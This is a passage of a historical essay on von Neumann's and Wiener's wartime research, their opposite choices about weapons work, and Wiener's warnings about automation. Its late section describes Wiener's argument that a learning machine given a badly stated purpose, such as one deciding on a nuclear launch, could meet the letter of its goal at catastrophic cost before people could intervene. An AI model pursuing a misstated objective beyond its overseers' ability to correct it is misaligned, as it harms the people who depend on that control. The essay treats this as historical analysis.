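# John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener on weapons work and the dangers of automation

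## What the two men did, from wartime research to 1957

John von Neumann (1903–1957) and Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) were mathematicians who helped found the study of computers and automatic control in the United States. Both did military research in the Second World War, and they respected each other's work. After 1945 von Neumann kept working for the armed services and the nuclear weapons programme. Wiener publicly refused to do military work in January 1947, and he spent much of his later life warning about how governments and companies might use automatic machines.

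Wiener's father, a professor of Slavic languages at Harvard, schooled him at home. Wiener finished college at fourteen, took a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, and in 1919 joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he stayed. His early work gave mathematicians a rigorous way to reason about whole families of irregular curves. Von Neumann took his doctorate in Budapest at twenty-two, came to Princeton University in 1930, and in 1933 moved to the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research centre in the same town. He gave quantum theory a mathematical framework and largely founded game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others choose. By the start of the war he was also a leading expert on shock and detonation waves, according to *An early history of computing at Princeton* (Edwards, 2012).

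### Aiming at where the aircraft will be

In September 1940, with German aircraft bombing Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services. He soon began working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) explains that a shell could take up to 20 seconds to reach its target. A bomber flying at 120 metres a second would travel 2.4 kilometres in that time, so the gunner had to aim that far ahead of it. The pilot would also start to dodge once the first shells burst.

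The simplest rule extends the plane's present course in a straight line, which fails as soon as the pilot turns. But Wiener (1948) pointed out in *Cybernetics* that a pilot can't turn entirely at will. If he could, he would be very hard to hit. Too sharp a turn makes him black out or breaks up the plane. The controls change the plane's acceleration first, then its velocity, and only then its position. A frightened pilot also tends to fall back on the manoeuvres he learned in training. So even though the plane's path is irregular, its past positions give some information about where it will go.

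Wiener worked on the problem with Julian Bigelow, a young engineer formerly of IBM who flew as a hobby. They tested their first predictor on a graph made of two straight lines meeting at an angle. It swung violently at the corner. The better a design followed smooth curves, the worse it behaved at corners. They came to think that no design could avoid this trade-off, so they looked for the best compromise.

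If the plane's position at time t is f(t) and the lead time is a, the apparatus must use positions up to time t to compute p(t), its prediction of f(t + a). The miss is f(t + a) − p(t). Wiener and Bigelow sought the rule that minimises the long-run average of the squared miss. The best rule depends on the statistics of the flights, so a predictor for smooth flying differs from one for erratic flying. The minimisation led to an integral equation close to one that Wiener had already studied with the mathematician Eberhard Hopf, and the solution was simple enough to build from resistors, coils and condensers. Wiener (1956), in *I Am a Mathematician*, admitted that he had chosen the square for ease of computation rather than for its military meaning. A shell that misses by 300 metres is as useless as one that misses by 200, but its squared miss is more than twice as large.

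To imitate a pilot under strain, Wiener and Julian Bigelow had a person chase a moving spot of light across the ceiling with a second spot, using a crank that responded late and felt wrong. Their apparatus could predict the resulting curve about half a second ahead, which officials who saw it found uncanny. The anti-aircraft guns needed predictions up to twenty seconds ahead, but Najafi and Galison report that the apparatus never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead and that data from one operator served poorly for predicting another.

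The device was never used in combat. Wiener wrote in 1948 that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Army chose a simpler design from Bell Laboratories because it wanted something it could mass-produce quickly. Dyson added that neither system could hit aircraft reliably until the proximity fuse, which explodes a shell when it passes near its target, arrived in 1944. But designers of gun controls used Wiener's theory freely during the war. He had written it up in a restricted report that engineers called the "yellow peril" after its cover.

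### Feedback and cybernetics

The gun work also gave Wiener his main idea, feedback, which means using the measured result of an action to correct the next one. A heavy gun turret turns stiffly when its grease is cold and easily when it is warm, so the same push on the lever gives different results. If a device measures the gap between where the gun points and where it should point, and drives the motor in proportion to that gap, the temperature of the grease matters much less. Stronger correction helps up to a point, but beyond that the turret overshoots, corrects back, overshoots further, and oscillates wildly.

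Pilots and gunners seemed to Wiener and Bigelow to steer in the same way, by watching their errors and correcting them. If so, human control should be able to fail like the turret. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients were steady at rest but swung more and more widely when they reached for something. Rosenblueth answered at once that physicians knew the condition well. It is called purpose tremor and often accompanies injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that governs organised movement.

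This was good evidence that feedback plays a part in voluntary movement. It did not identify the nerves involved, and Lamm, in *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, treats it as an account of how the tremor could arise. Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow went further in a 1943 paper. They defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour directed to a goal, judged from the outside, and applied the definition to both machines and animals. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that the definition covered almost anything, even a roulette wheel with a lead weight in its rim. Wiener and Rosenblueth accepted that the wheel was purposeful but classed it as passive, unlike active devices such as guided torpedoes.

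In the summer of 1947 Wiener and his colleagues chose the name "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### Von Neumann's war

Von Neumann had worked with the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory since 1937. He joined the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance in 1941 and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, in 1943. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, needed his knowledge of shock waves. The equations for such problems mostly can't be solved with pen and paper, which drew him to computers. A chance meeting with Herman Goldstine, an Army mathematician, at the Aberdeen railway station led him to ENIAC, the electronic computer then under construction at the University of Pennsylvania. Edwards records that ENIAC ran a classified calculation for Los Alamos in 1945 that took a million punched cards. In June of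 that year, von Neumann issued a report on ENIAC's planned successor that divided the computer into arithmetic unit, control, memory, input and output, a design most later computers followed.

The chemist Harold Urey asked Wiener for help with a problem in separating uranium for the same project. Wiener recalled that he was busy with predictors, did not think himself specially qualified, showed no enthusiasm and heard nothing more. He took no stand at the time, but was later very glad he had stayed out of the project.

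### Brains, computers and an engineer

By now the two men's interests overlapped. In 1940 Wiener had sent Bush a memorandum recommending that computing machines be digital, use electronic tubes and binary arithmetic, store data in erasable form and run without human intervention. Bush thought the proposal too remote to help in the war. By Wiener's account, he and von Neumann then called a meeting of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton to compare computers with nervous systems. Wiener dated it to the late winter of 1943–44; Najafi and Galison date the first meeting of the Teleological Society, which seems to be the same gathering, to 1945. From 1946 both men took a leading part in the Macy conferences in New York, where some twenty people from different sciences met for two days at a time to discuss feedback in living things and societies.

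On 29 November 1946 von Neumann sent Wiener a long letter about how to study the brain. He had grown frustrated with neurology, whose methods he compared to trying to understand ENIAC with no instrument smaller than about two feet across and no means of intervention "more delicate than playing with a fire hose". He proposed starting with viruses, which are far simpler, and understanding them completely. "I am most anxious to have your reaction to these suggestions," he added, in a passage Dyson quoted in The New York Review of Books.

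Viruses interested von Neumann because they reproduce, and in lectures in 1948 and 1949 he showed how a machine could do the same. One part builds any machine from a description, and another copies descriptions. A controller runs the two in turn and attaches a copy of the description to the finished product. Given a description of all three parts, the machine builds another like itself, including the description. Lamm observes that living cells treat DNA similarly, both following it as instructions and copying it as it stands. Wiener came to biology differently, working with Rosenblueth on the twitching muscles of cats.

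Bigelow also linked the two men. Late in 1945 von Neumann started a project to build a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study, now usually called the IAS machine, and he needed an engineer. Wiener recommended Bigelow, his wartime partner. Both mathematicians met Bigelow in Princeton, and he became the project's chief engineer in 1946.

### The break of January 1947

In December 1946, less than six weeks after von Neumann's letter, Wiener wrote an open letter declining to supply a wartime paper to a researcher working on missiles. *The Atlantic Monthly* printed it the next month. A former colleague then proposed him, without asking him, for a computing project in California. The Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, was to run the project, but Wiener expected the armed services to occupy its facilities for years, so he declined. He wrote in his memoir that he would probably have declined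 anyway, since he did not see himself as an administrator.

Wiener was still due to speak at a Harvard symposium on calculating machines, sponsored jointly by the university and the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. About two weeks beforehand he asked the organiser, Howard Aiken, to release him, saying that he could not accept one military association after rejecting another. He thought they had agreed to do it quietly, but Aiken crossed out Wiener's name on the printed programmes. Reporters noticed and asked whether this had to do with the *Atlantic* letter. Wiener said that it had, and Aiken concluded that he was the victim of a plot. The withdrawal made national news, according to Strand's *The ‘Rebellious Scientist’ Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*.

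Wiener's memoir dates the start of these events to the fall of 1944, which cannot be right for the symposium. *A Symposium of Large Scale Digital Calculating Machinery*, the contemporary record, dates it to 7–10 January 1947 and records 336 participants. Visitors saw a new machine that Harvard was assembling for the Navy's proving ground. Bigelow registered as the Institute's chief engineer, and Goldstine, by then von Neumann's closest colleague on the IAS machine, gave a paper on coding. Many people came from MIT. The director of its electronics laboratory chaired a session, and Samuel Caldwell, the engineer who had placed Wiener's first ideas on prediction under secrecy during the war, spoke on "Publication, classification, and patents".

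### How far the refusal held

Wiener himself mostly avoided weapons work. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity, agreed to pay for his five-year programme of research with Rosenblueth, split between Mexico and MIT. In November 1948 Wiener published a second essay, saying he still saw no reason to hand over results he thought people would misuse.

Wiener could not take back the work he had already done, and he had not kept his research from the military as strictly as the *Atlantic* letter suggests. Shortly before the Harvard affair, he lectured at Princeton on prediction theory, knowing that the material could serve military ends. He explained that he had counted on the abstractness of the talk and the inertia of his colleagues. The "yellow peril" came out as an ordinary book in 1949, with the government's permission, and in 1956 he noted with some pride that it still played an important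 part in American research, including military research.

Wiener also stayed at MIT, which got some of its money from the military. According to *Military Roots*, a chapter of the history *Creating the Computer*, the Navy had paid for much of MIT's prewar research on servomechanisms (machines that steer by feedback), and the War Department had paid for much of its work on the differential analyser, the mechanical calculator on which Wiener first tried out his predictor. The chapter adds that the armed services also largely financed the development of computers after the war. The Research Laboratory of Electronics, where several of Wiener's collaborators worked, got its core funding from a joint contract with the Army, Navy and Air Force. Wiener's refusal therefore applied to his own new work and appearances, but not to MIT or his colleagues there.

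### The IAS machine and von Neumann's last posts

Von Neumann accepted the kind of funding that Wiener refused. The Army's Ordnance Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons and nuclear power after the war, paid for most of the IAS machine. The Navy and Air Force were also contributing by the early 1950s. In return, the funders wanted plans for building their own machines, and Los Alamos and the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen each built one. The finished IAS machine had about 2,000 vacuum tubes, compared with about 16,000 in ENIAC, and a memory of 1,024 words.

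The machine's main early use was for work on the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1951 a group from Los Alamos ran a single program on it nonstop for 60 days, and on 1 November 1952 the United States tested the first such bomb in the Marshall Islands. Scientists also used the machine for a great deal of unclassified research. The astronomer Martin Schwarzschild studied how stars evolve, and a group under Jules Charney forecast weather. Wiener criticised the weather project on technical grounds. He thought von Neumann was treating the atmosphere like a planetary orbit, which can be computed forward from known starting conditions, even though weather stations supply only a few readings with enormous gaps between them. As with the anti-aircraft predictor, he argued that any sound method would have to account statistically for what nobody had measured.

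Von Neumann meanwhile sat on one government committee after another. In 1953 and 1954 he chaired the group of scientists that urged the Air Force to speed up its work on intercontinental missiles, and in 1955 he joined the AEC. That August he felt a severe pain in his shoulder, and doctors soon diagnosed bone cancer. Early in 1956 he went to the White House in a wheelchair to receive the Medal of Freedom from President Eisenhower. He died at Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, in February 1957.

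## The reasons for refusing weapons work and for taking part

Wiener set out his reasons for refusing weapons work in one short open letter. Von Neumann gave some of his reasons for taking part when he testified at a government hearing in 1954, and a journalist reported others just after his death. In 1955 he also published an essay on why he thought bans on dangerous technologies would fail.

### Wiener's letter

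An engineer at the aircraft company Boeing had asked Wiener for his wartime paper, according to Triclot (2006) in *Norbert Wiener’s politics and the history of cybernetics*. In his reply, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) began by noting that scholars had always given information to anyone who seriously asked for it. He broke with this custom because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He argued that scientists whose results could kill people on that scale had to consider who would receive them.

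Wiener objected to continuing wartime secrecy in peacetime. The wartime rules had kept scientists from talking freely even to others on the same project. If that continued, he thought, scientists would lose all responsibility for their work, and science itself would eventually die. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but he insisted on having a part in such decisions: "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate."

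Wiener argued that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. In the present state of civilisation, he wrote, spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that somebody would use it. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect no civilians at home, and that having them would endanger the United States by encouraging "the tragic insolence of the military mind". He did not want to take part in bombing or poisoning defenceless people, so he had to take responsibility for whom he shared information with. He did not expect to publish anything more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

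Wiener's claims about missiles are the weakest part of his argument. A guided missile can protect civilians by shooting down a bomber, which was the purpose of Wiener's own war work. Missiles may also protect people by deterring an enemy who fears retaliation, but Wiener did not discuss deterrence. His prediction about their use has held only in part. Armies have fired guided missiles with ordinary explosives in many wars, but no state has yet fired one with a nuclear warhead at an enemy.

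In his 1956 memoir, quoted in Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* (2017), Wiener also warned that a few thousand people could now threaten millions with destruction while running no immediate risk themselves. This worry would hold even if missiles were useful for defence.

### What one refusal can achieve

Wiener conceded in the letter that he could refuse only "pro forma", because the paper belonged to the government and the engineer could ask the government for it. Wiener was glad that it was out of print, because the request gave him a chance to raise the moral question. He said he was sending the letter to other scientists so that they could make their own decisions about similar requests.

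Three months later James Fenwick, a columnist for the American socialist paper *Labor Action*, responded to this point in *Pure Science* (1947). He called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". He argued that nobody can tell which results will later have military uses, so a scientist who withholds some results should, to be consistent, withhold all of them.

That test seems to me too strict for this kind of decision, and for most others. Wiener knew what use a missile engineer had for a paper on prediction, but he had no such knowledge about his studies of cat muscle. A rule can settle the clear cases even if it leaves others in doubt. Wiener did face doubtful cases, as his Princeton lecture on prediction theory shows.

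Fenwick also asked how anyone could condemn killing civilians with missiles yet accept the bombing of whole cities in "normal" war, and why killing a civilian was worse than killing a civilian whom the state had put in uniform. Wiener's letter had not defended the bombing of cities, but it had not said which kinds of killing he would accept either. He should have explained this, since he had spent the war trying to hit pilots. Fenwick added that scientists, including Einstein, had brought nuclear fission to the attention of the armed services. Wiener had already written that scientists handed over the power, so this objection mainly weakens his harsh criticism of the military.

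Fenwick's larger argument was that only big business and the state could now pay for serious research. Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. He therefore called one scientist's withdrawal a "brave but utopian gesture". He believed only socialism would remove the causes of war.

Whether a refusal achieves anything depends partly on how easily someone else can do the work and partly on whether others follow the example. Wiener had given up on stopping the engineer but hoped that others would follow him. *Technology and Society* places later groups in his tradition, such as the Union of Concerned Scientists, which two MIT physicists founded in 1969, but it gives no evidence that his letter prompted them. It does report that he turned down Defense Department money and, according to the historian Ronald Kline, missed recognition he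 might otherwise have had, while military-funded laboratories took up cybernetics.

A person can also refuse to take part in killing without expecting to prevent it. Some of Wiener's letter reads this way, since he wrote that he did not "desire to participate". Fenwick's complaint about utility has little force against that reason. But it is a reason for avoiding personal complicity, and Wiener plainly wanted to do more than that.

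### Von Neumann on the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb

In December 1953 the AEC suspended the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. It held a closed hearing the next spring and then revoked the clearance. The Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

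Part of the case concerned Oppenheimer's opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann testified in Oppenheimer's defence on 27 April 1954, and his testimony is reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). He had disagreed with Oppenheimer about the bomb and wanted "a very accelerated program", but he did not doubt Oppenheimer's loyalty. Each had tried to persuade the other in December 1949, and they had stayed on good terms.

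Von Neumann summarised Oppenheimer's case for the board in some detail:

- A crash programme would disrupt work on fission bombs, which the AEC already knew how to build.
- Much bigger explosions were not proportionately more useful in war.
- The Soviet Union would follow whatever the United States did, and the United States was probably the more vulnerable of the two.
- This might be the last opportunity to negotiate control and disarmament.

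Von Neumann said less about his own reasons. When a lawyer asked whether Oppenheimer had called the weapon immoral, von Neumann said he took it for granted that Oppenheimer thought so, and described his own view on that as "quite hard boiled".

By his own account, von Neumann regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy even while it was an American ally. In 1954 the chairman asked him whether, at Los Alamos, he would have treated someone seeking secrets for the Russians differently from someone seeking them for the British. He said yes, because he thought war with Russia within ten years was likely and war with England was not. He described the Second World War as "triangular", with two enemies of the United States fighting each other. Hindsight may have made his earlier view seem clearer than it was.

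Other witnesses spoke more directly about whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist, said the Soviet Union was behind in fission bombs and would therefore go straight for the hydrogen bomb. He thought the United States had to try even if the odds against success were a hundred to one, because the nation's existence was at stake. Vannevar Bush agreed that the Soviet Union would want the weapon but thought it would gain more from it than the United States would. He reasoned that the United States had fission bombs equal to 500,000 tons of TNT and little need for anything larger, whereas the Soviet Union would be targeting cities the size of New York and Chicago. Bush was also sure that the American test of 1952 had given Soviet scientists useful information, which would mean that the programme von Neumann wanted to accelerate had also helped the Soviet Union, the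 country he feared.

### The remark about preventive war

Von Neumann's best-known words on the Soviet Union appear in his obituary in *Life* magazine of 25 February 1957, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957). Blair wrote that after the war von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviets had their own. Von Neumann thought the world had grown too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He believed world government was inevitable but could not come while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. He thought war with the Russians was "not a question of whether but when". Blair reported that he said in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?", and that if the answer was five o'clock today, he would ask why not one o'clock.

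This is the earliest known printing of the remark. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a notice of William Poundstone's book about von Neumann and game theory, dates the quotation's appearance in *Life* to 1950. That is probably the year Blair gave for the remark rather than the year *Life* printed it.

The only source for the exact words is one journalist, Blair, who wrote after von Neumann's death and named neither a listener nor an occasion. Blair had talked to people who knew von Neumann well, and he admired him, so he had no obvious motive to invent the line. It also fits a man who called himself hard boiled. The date is a little awkward, because the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, and by 1950 it was too late to strike before it had any. Von Neumann could still have wanted to strike before it had many. I think he probably held the general position, but the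 quotation is a good story that may or may not be accurate.

The reasoning behind it depends heavily on the word "when". Suppose a war now would kill N people, a later war would kill L people, and the chance of the later war is p. Counting deaths alone, striking now is better only if N is smaller than p × L. Von Neumann's "when" sets p to 1, so any growth in the destructiveness of war favours an early attack. If p is 0.2, striking now is better only if the later war would be more than five times as deadly. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the all-out war he expected, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. This shows that the war was not inevitable, though it doesn't prove that the chance was small in 1950.

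The case for building weapons is separate from the case for starting a war. Someone who thinks a strong arsenal can deter an attack has a reason to work on missiles and a reason not to strike first.

### The essay of 1955

Soon after joining the AEC, von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (*Fortune*, June 1955) that technology had outgrown the earth. Machines had become much faster, but human reactions and habits had not, so people had mostly used the extra speed to do larger things over larger areas in the same time. For two centuries, expansion into new territory had absorbed the strain, but now the area affected was close to the whole planet.

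Von Neumann wrote that technology was outgrowing the size of countries, and that this appeared first in war. By 1940, Russia was the only continental European power big enough to survive a major defeat without collapsing. He expected that any nation would soon be as vulnerable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Even a minor nuclear invention, he warned, might decide a war before the other side could respond.

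Von Neumann expected the same problem to spread beyond weapons by 1980, with almost free nuclear energy, much more automation and deliberate control of the climate. He traced automation from the governor on James Watt's steam engine to computers with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, which made only a few errors a day or week. He was sure such machines would control industrial processes and help with economic planning. Like Wiener, he thought better control was really better communication inside an organisation or machine. But he discussed automation as a gain in efficiency and did not ask what would happen to the workers it replaced.

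Von Neumann used climate control to show how closely a technology's uses and harms are linked. Spreading a thin layer of dark material on ice would make it absorb more sunlight and melt, for about the cost of a railway system. The knowledge needed to improve one country's weather would also let a government damage another's. He argued that the more useful a technology was, the more it could destabilise the world.

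He then gave his reasons for thinking that bans would fail:

- The parts of science and technology are so entangled that in the long run only a halt to all progress would work. "It is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs", he wrote, and attempts to keep military science apart from open science had lasted perhaps five years.
- A ban would have to last, whereas a military secret can be worth keeping for only a few years.
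- Anyone who broke the ban could gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce it everywhere. An authority able to do that could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban necessary.
- Industrial society would not accept it. He thought this the most important reason, and he could imagine such restraint only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

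Von Neumann wrote that abolishing war would be better, but he doubted that people would manage it. The revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He wrote that "there is no cure" for progress. He called for new political forms but would not say what they should be.

I think von Neumann's argument about enforcement is good but proves less than he wanted. Governments have since agreed to treaties banning biological weapons (1972) and hostile changes to the environment (1977) without a world government. The Soviet Union signed the first and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which is the cheating he predicted. But a ban that some governments break may still slow a technology down or make it rarer. He allowed that a few years' delay could be worth having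 in military secrecy, and I find it hard to see why it would be worthless elsewhere.

Von Neumann's own remedy also needs more defence than he gave it. If each year carries an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of surviving 25 years is about 78%, and of surviving a century about 37%. Good daily judgement might lower the yearly risk, but it would have to keep lowering it for long-term survival to remain likely. Von Neumann took comfort from humanity's survival of earlier tests, but by his own account those came when there was still room to absorb the damage.

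### Suppression, bans and refusal

Wiener finished the introduction to *Cybernetics* in November 1947, ten months after his letter appeared. In it he wrote that he and his colleagues could not suppress the new techniques of automatic control. The techniques "belong to the age", he wrote, and holding them back would only leave them to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought the best that scientists could do was to help the public understand where the work was heading and keep their own research in fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some colleagues hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the power that cybernetics gave to the unscrupulous, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

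He was writing there about a whole field, whereas the letter concerned one paper and one missile project. But the concession still raises a problem for the letter. If the worst engineers take over when scrupulous people hold back, scrupulous people seem to have a reason to stay in. Triclot describes how Wiener moved from withholding his work to publicising it as widely as he could, since others would soon reach the same results and might care less about the consequences. Publicity addresses the problem for computers and automatic factories, where public knowledge might help workers prepare, but it is a poor answer for missiles, because publicising a design helps the people who want to build it.

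Wiener could reply that staying in weapons work gives a scientist little say over how the results are used. The Oppenheimer case supports him. Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers recommended against accelerating the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, and President Truman rejected their advice in January 1950. Four years later the AEC listed that opposition among its charges against Oppenheimer. Bush told the board that people could read the charges as "placing a man on trial because he held opinions". Von Neumann had plenty of influence, and Blair describes Cabinet members coming to his hospital room for advice. But he mostly wanted what the government already wanted, so his career is little evidence of what a dissenter could have achieved from inside.

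Von Neumann's case against bans does not show that an individual scientist is wrong to refuse. A ban fails if others can gain by breaking it, but one scientist can keep refusing without any enforcement, even while everyone else carries on. Only his point about lions and lambs also applies to refusal, because a scientist who wants to avoid harmful work has to guess where it will lead. This is close to Fenwick's objection, and it makes refusal difficult in doubtful cases but not in clear ones.

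Von Neumann needed a different premise to defend taking part, either that the weapons made the world safer or that someone else would have built them just as soon. The second is hard to believe in his case. Blair reported that his work on implosion, the method of setting off a bomb by crushing its core inward, brought the atomic bomb forward by at least a year, and that his work with computers brought the hydrogen bomb forward by months. If those estimates are even roughly right, his refusal would have significantly delayed the bombs. Whether the delay would have been good depends on what the Soviet Union would have done with the time, and he and Oppenheimer had failed to persuade each other on that question.

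## Wiener's warning about automation and the replies to it

Wiener gave two warnings about automatic machines, and either could be right without the other. He expected employers to use the machines to replace workers on a scale that would ruin many people. He also feared that machines would carry out the purposes people gave them, but with results nobody wanted, and too fast for anyone to stop them.

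### Workers in competition with machines

Wiener used the word "automation" to mean giving machines the work of control and judgement as well as physical work. In *Cybernetics* he compared its effect on wages to that of slavery. An employer who can get a job done by machine for a dollar has no reason to pay a person more. He argued that workers who accept competition with slave labour also accept its conditions. People who dug with picks were already unable to compete with steam shovels at any wage they could live on.

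He expected the new machines to do the same to the brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive, as skilled carpenters had survived the first industrial revolution, but the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Wiener's answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he thought would take a good deal of planning and struggle to achieve.

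Wiener took the problem to the trade unions but at first made no progress. In a passage of *Cybernetics* reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he explains that union officials knew how to handle disputes over pay and conditions, but most had gone straight from manual work into administration and had no training for questions about whether labour would survive.

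In August 1949 Wiener tried again with Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union. In the letter, published as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he said a large company had asked him for advice on automatic controls and he had refused. He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two years if a war took workers into the armed services. He suggested that the union might get into the business itself and keep the profits for labour. If Reuther preferred to suppress the ideas, Wiener would support that too, though he warned that other people would soon have them.

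In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) gave the public the same estimate of ten to twenty years. He wrote that unemployment from automation would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". In August 1950, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported that he predicted a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (reprinted by Afflictor). According to *Time*, many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism.

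### How the forecast fared

Companies adopted computers quickly. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, counts seven general-purpose digital computers in American manufacturing in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In some factories the effect on jobs was as drastic as Wiener had expected. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, reports that ten men in 1964 could make as many engine blocks as 400 had made in 1954.

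But the mass unemployment did not come. The American rate averaged 6.7% in 1961, the worst year of that decade, and 3.5% in 1969, compared with about a quarter of the workforce in 1933. Unemployment fell to about 3% during the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, but that war was smaller than the one Wiener had in mind, so it is a weak test of his two-year forecast.

Engine-block production was not typical of the wider economy. Its output per worker rose by about 45% a year, whereas Harrington puts the rise in output per hour across private industry at 3.1% a year between 1958 and 1963. Computers also suited fewer industries than Wiener supposed. The New York Review of Books described a Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 could use computers to control production in the coming decade. Eight of those, including oil refining, already used few workers.

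Economists had a more general reply, which Rough Type's *Technological unemployment, then and now* summarises. When workers produce more, people have more money to spend, and workers are needed to make what they buy. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), some at the time blamed unemployment on weak demand and others blamed automation. Reuther took a position between the two. He bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace people with machines, and later put more emphasis on retraining and on aid for places that had lost their factories.

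Wiener had become less gloomy by the 1954 edition of his book because he had met business managers who took the danger seriously. But ten years later, he wrote in *God and Golem, Inc.* that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural.

Wiener's reasoning about wages is sound for a single job. It extends to the whole workforce only if people who lose one job can do nothing else that employers will pay for, and in the 1950s and 1960s most of them could do other paid work. So he was wrong about the date and the scale. The argument would apply to machines that could do nearly everything people do for less money, and the record up to 1970 provides little evidence about such machines.

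He also thought that society could avoid the harm. In 1949 he wrote an essay for *The New York Times*, which never ran it. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* presents the essay as a prediction of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". But in the fuller quotation in a piece by the journalist John Markoff, Wiener wrote that this cruelty would follow if factories combined the new machines with the value they placed on human beings at the time.

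### Machines that nobody can correct in time

Wiener (1960) gave his fullest account of the danger of losing control ten years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued against the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His evidence was a machine that played checkers (draughts).

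The simplest game-playing machine scores each possible move on features such as the pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move. If x₁, x₂ and so on measure the features, the score might be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each w is a weight the programmer has fixed. The machine plays the move with the highest score. Because the weights don't change, an opponent who finds a trick that works can keep using it.

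A learning machine changes how it chooses moves based on its past results. From time to time it stops playing, reviews the record of earlier games, looks for the weights on a list of features that best match winning play, and continues with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers machines of the day could beat their own programmers. Wiener admitted that they were still clumsy at finishing off a won game and that people had chosen the features. But the machine set the weights itself, and its programmer couldn't predict what it would do.

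A machine's surprising behaviour is harmless if people have time to react. Wiener allowed that they could probably understand any machine's behaviour eventually, but this might take longer than the machine needed to finish its task. A driver who sees a wall too late to stop will hit it even if he understands the situation.

He then applied the idea of feedback, which he had taken from wartime gun control, to the people in charge of a machine. They correct it by seeing what it is doing wrong, so a working off switch isn't enough if they don't know when to use it. Wiener compared such people to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because they can't sense the position of their bodies.

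Wiener's example from business was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. It could bankrupt its owner by making a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. The example is slightly odd for the purpose, because the factory could do this damage without learning or great speed, and an owner who visited the warehouse would notice. The problem is that nobody connected production to sales.

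The military example is much stronger. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day help to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points at the cost of every interest the country had, "even that of national survival".

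Wiener concluded that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started must make sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". He compared the danger to the one in stories where magic grants wishes literally. In one of them, a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

The conclusion depends on the machine having a badly stated purpose and on people being unable to see what is happening and stop it. People who can intervene can correct the purpose as they go, and they have much less need to intervene if the purpose is exactly right. Learning makes both problems worse because it makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict and follow, and gives the machine more ways to satisfy the wording of its instructions without doing what people intended.

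### The quarrel over game theory

Von Neumann's game theory seemed to offer a rigorous way to program such machines. Its central idea for two-player contests is the minimax strategy, which secures the best result a player can get against the most damaging opponent. Wiener thought this was the wrong model of both how game-playing machines worked and how good players or commanders behaved.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show a coin. If the coins match, the matcher wins 1 from the opponent, and if they differ, the matcher loses 1. When the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent with probability q, the matcher's average gain per round is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The minimax strategy is to show heads half the time, which makes the average 0 whatever the opponent does. But if the opponent is known to show heads 70% of the time, a matcher who always shows heads wins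 70% of the rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.4 that the minimax strategy would give up.

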